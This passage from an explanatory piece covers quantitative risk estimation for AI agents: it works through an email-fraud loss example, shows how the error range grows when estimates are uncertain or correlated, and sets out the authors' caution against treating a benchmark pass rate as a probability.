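4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that could show how much AI changes them.
5. Have experts estimate the change for a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, which gives a range of possible totals.

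For email fraud against the office agent, the company might estimate that 5 groups of fraudsters each make 40 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and that each success loses the company $50,000. The central estimate of the annual loss is then 5 × 40 × 0.001 × $50,000, or $10,000.

Numbers like this make it possible to compare risks and let a regulator set a threshold. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A number is also easier to refute than a statement that AI will "significantly" increase fraud. If the company loses $300,000 to email fraud in the first year, it knows to revise the model.

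But the single figure doesn't show how uncertain its parts may be. Suppose we are 90% confident that each of the four estimates is within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total could be off by a factor of nine, which gives a range of about $1,100 to $90,000 around the central estimate of $10,000. If one mistaken belief about fraudsters affects all four estimates in the same direction, the factor is 81, and the range around the same estimate is about $120 to $810,000.

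Murray and colleagues report ranges for this reason, and they acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check their models against. They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. Because few people are experts in both AI and a particular danger, Murray and colleagues are also exploring the use of language models as estimators, after comparing the language models' answers with those of human experts.

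Yu and colleagues also want safety evaluations to use probabilities and severity, but they warn against calling a benchmark's pass rate a probability. They prefer "observed frequency", because the benchmark measures only resistance to particular prompts. If an expert starts from the pass rate of a benchmark that misses most attacks, the simulation will carry the error into its dollar figure, which will look more reliable than the benchmark.

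Whether a number is justified depends on the risk. The company can count ordinary payment errors, so an estimate with a confidence interval is reasonable. For fraud, it can only guess what attackers will do. Broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or more, would represent that uncertainty better than a single figure of $10,000, and the certificate should keep them separate from the estimate for ordinary errors. The model can't include kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, so for these the spending limit may be the only part of the certificate that restricts the loss.
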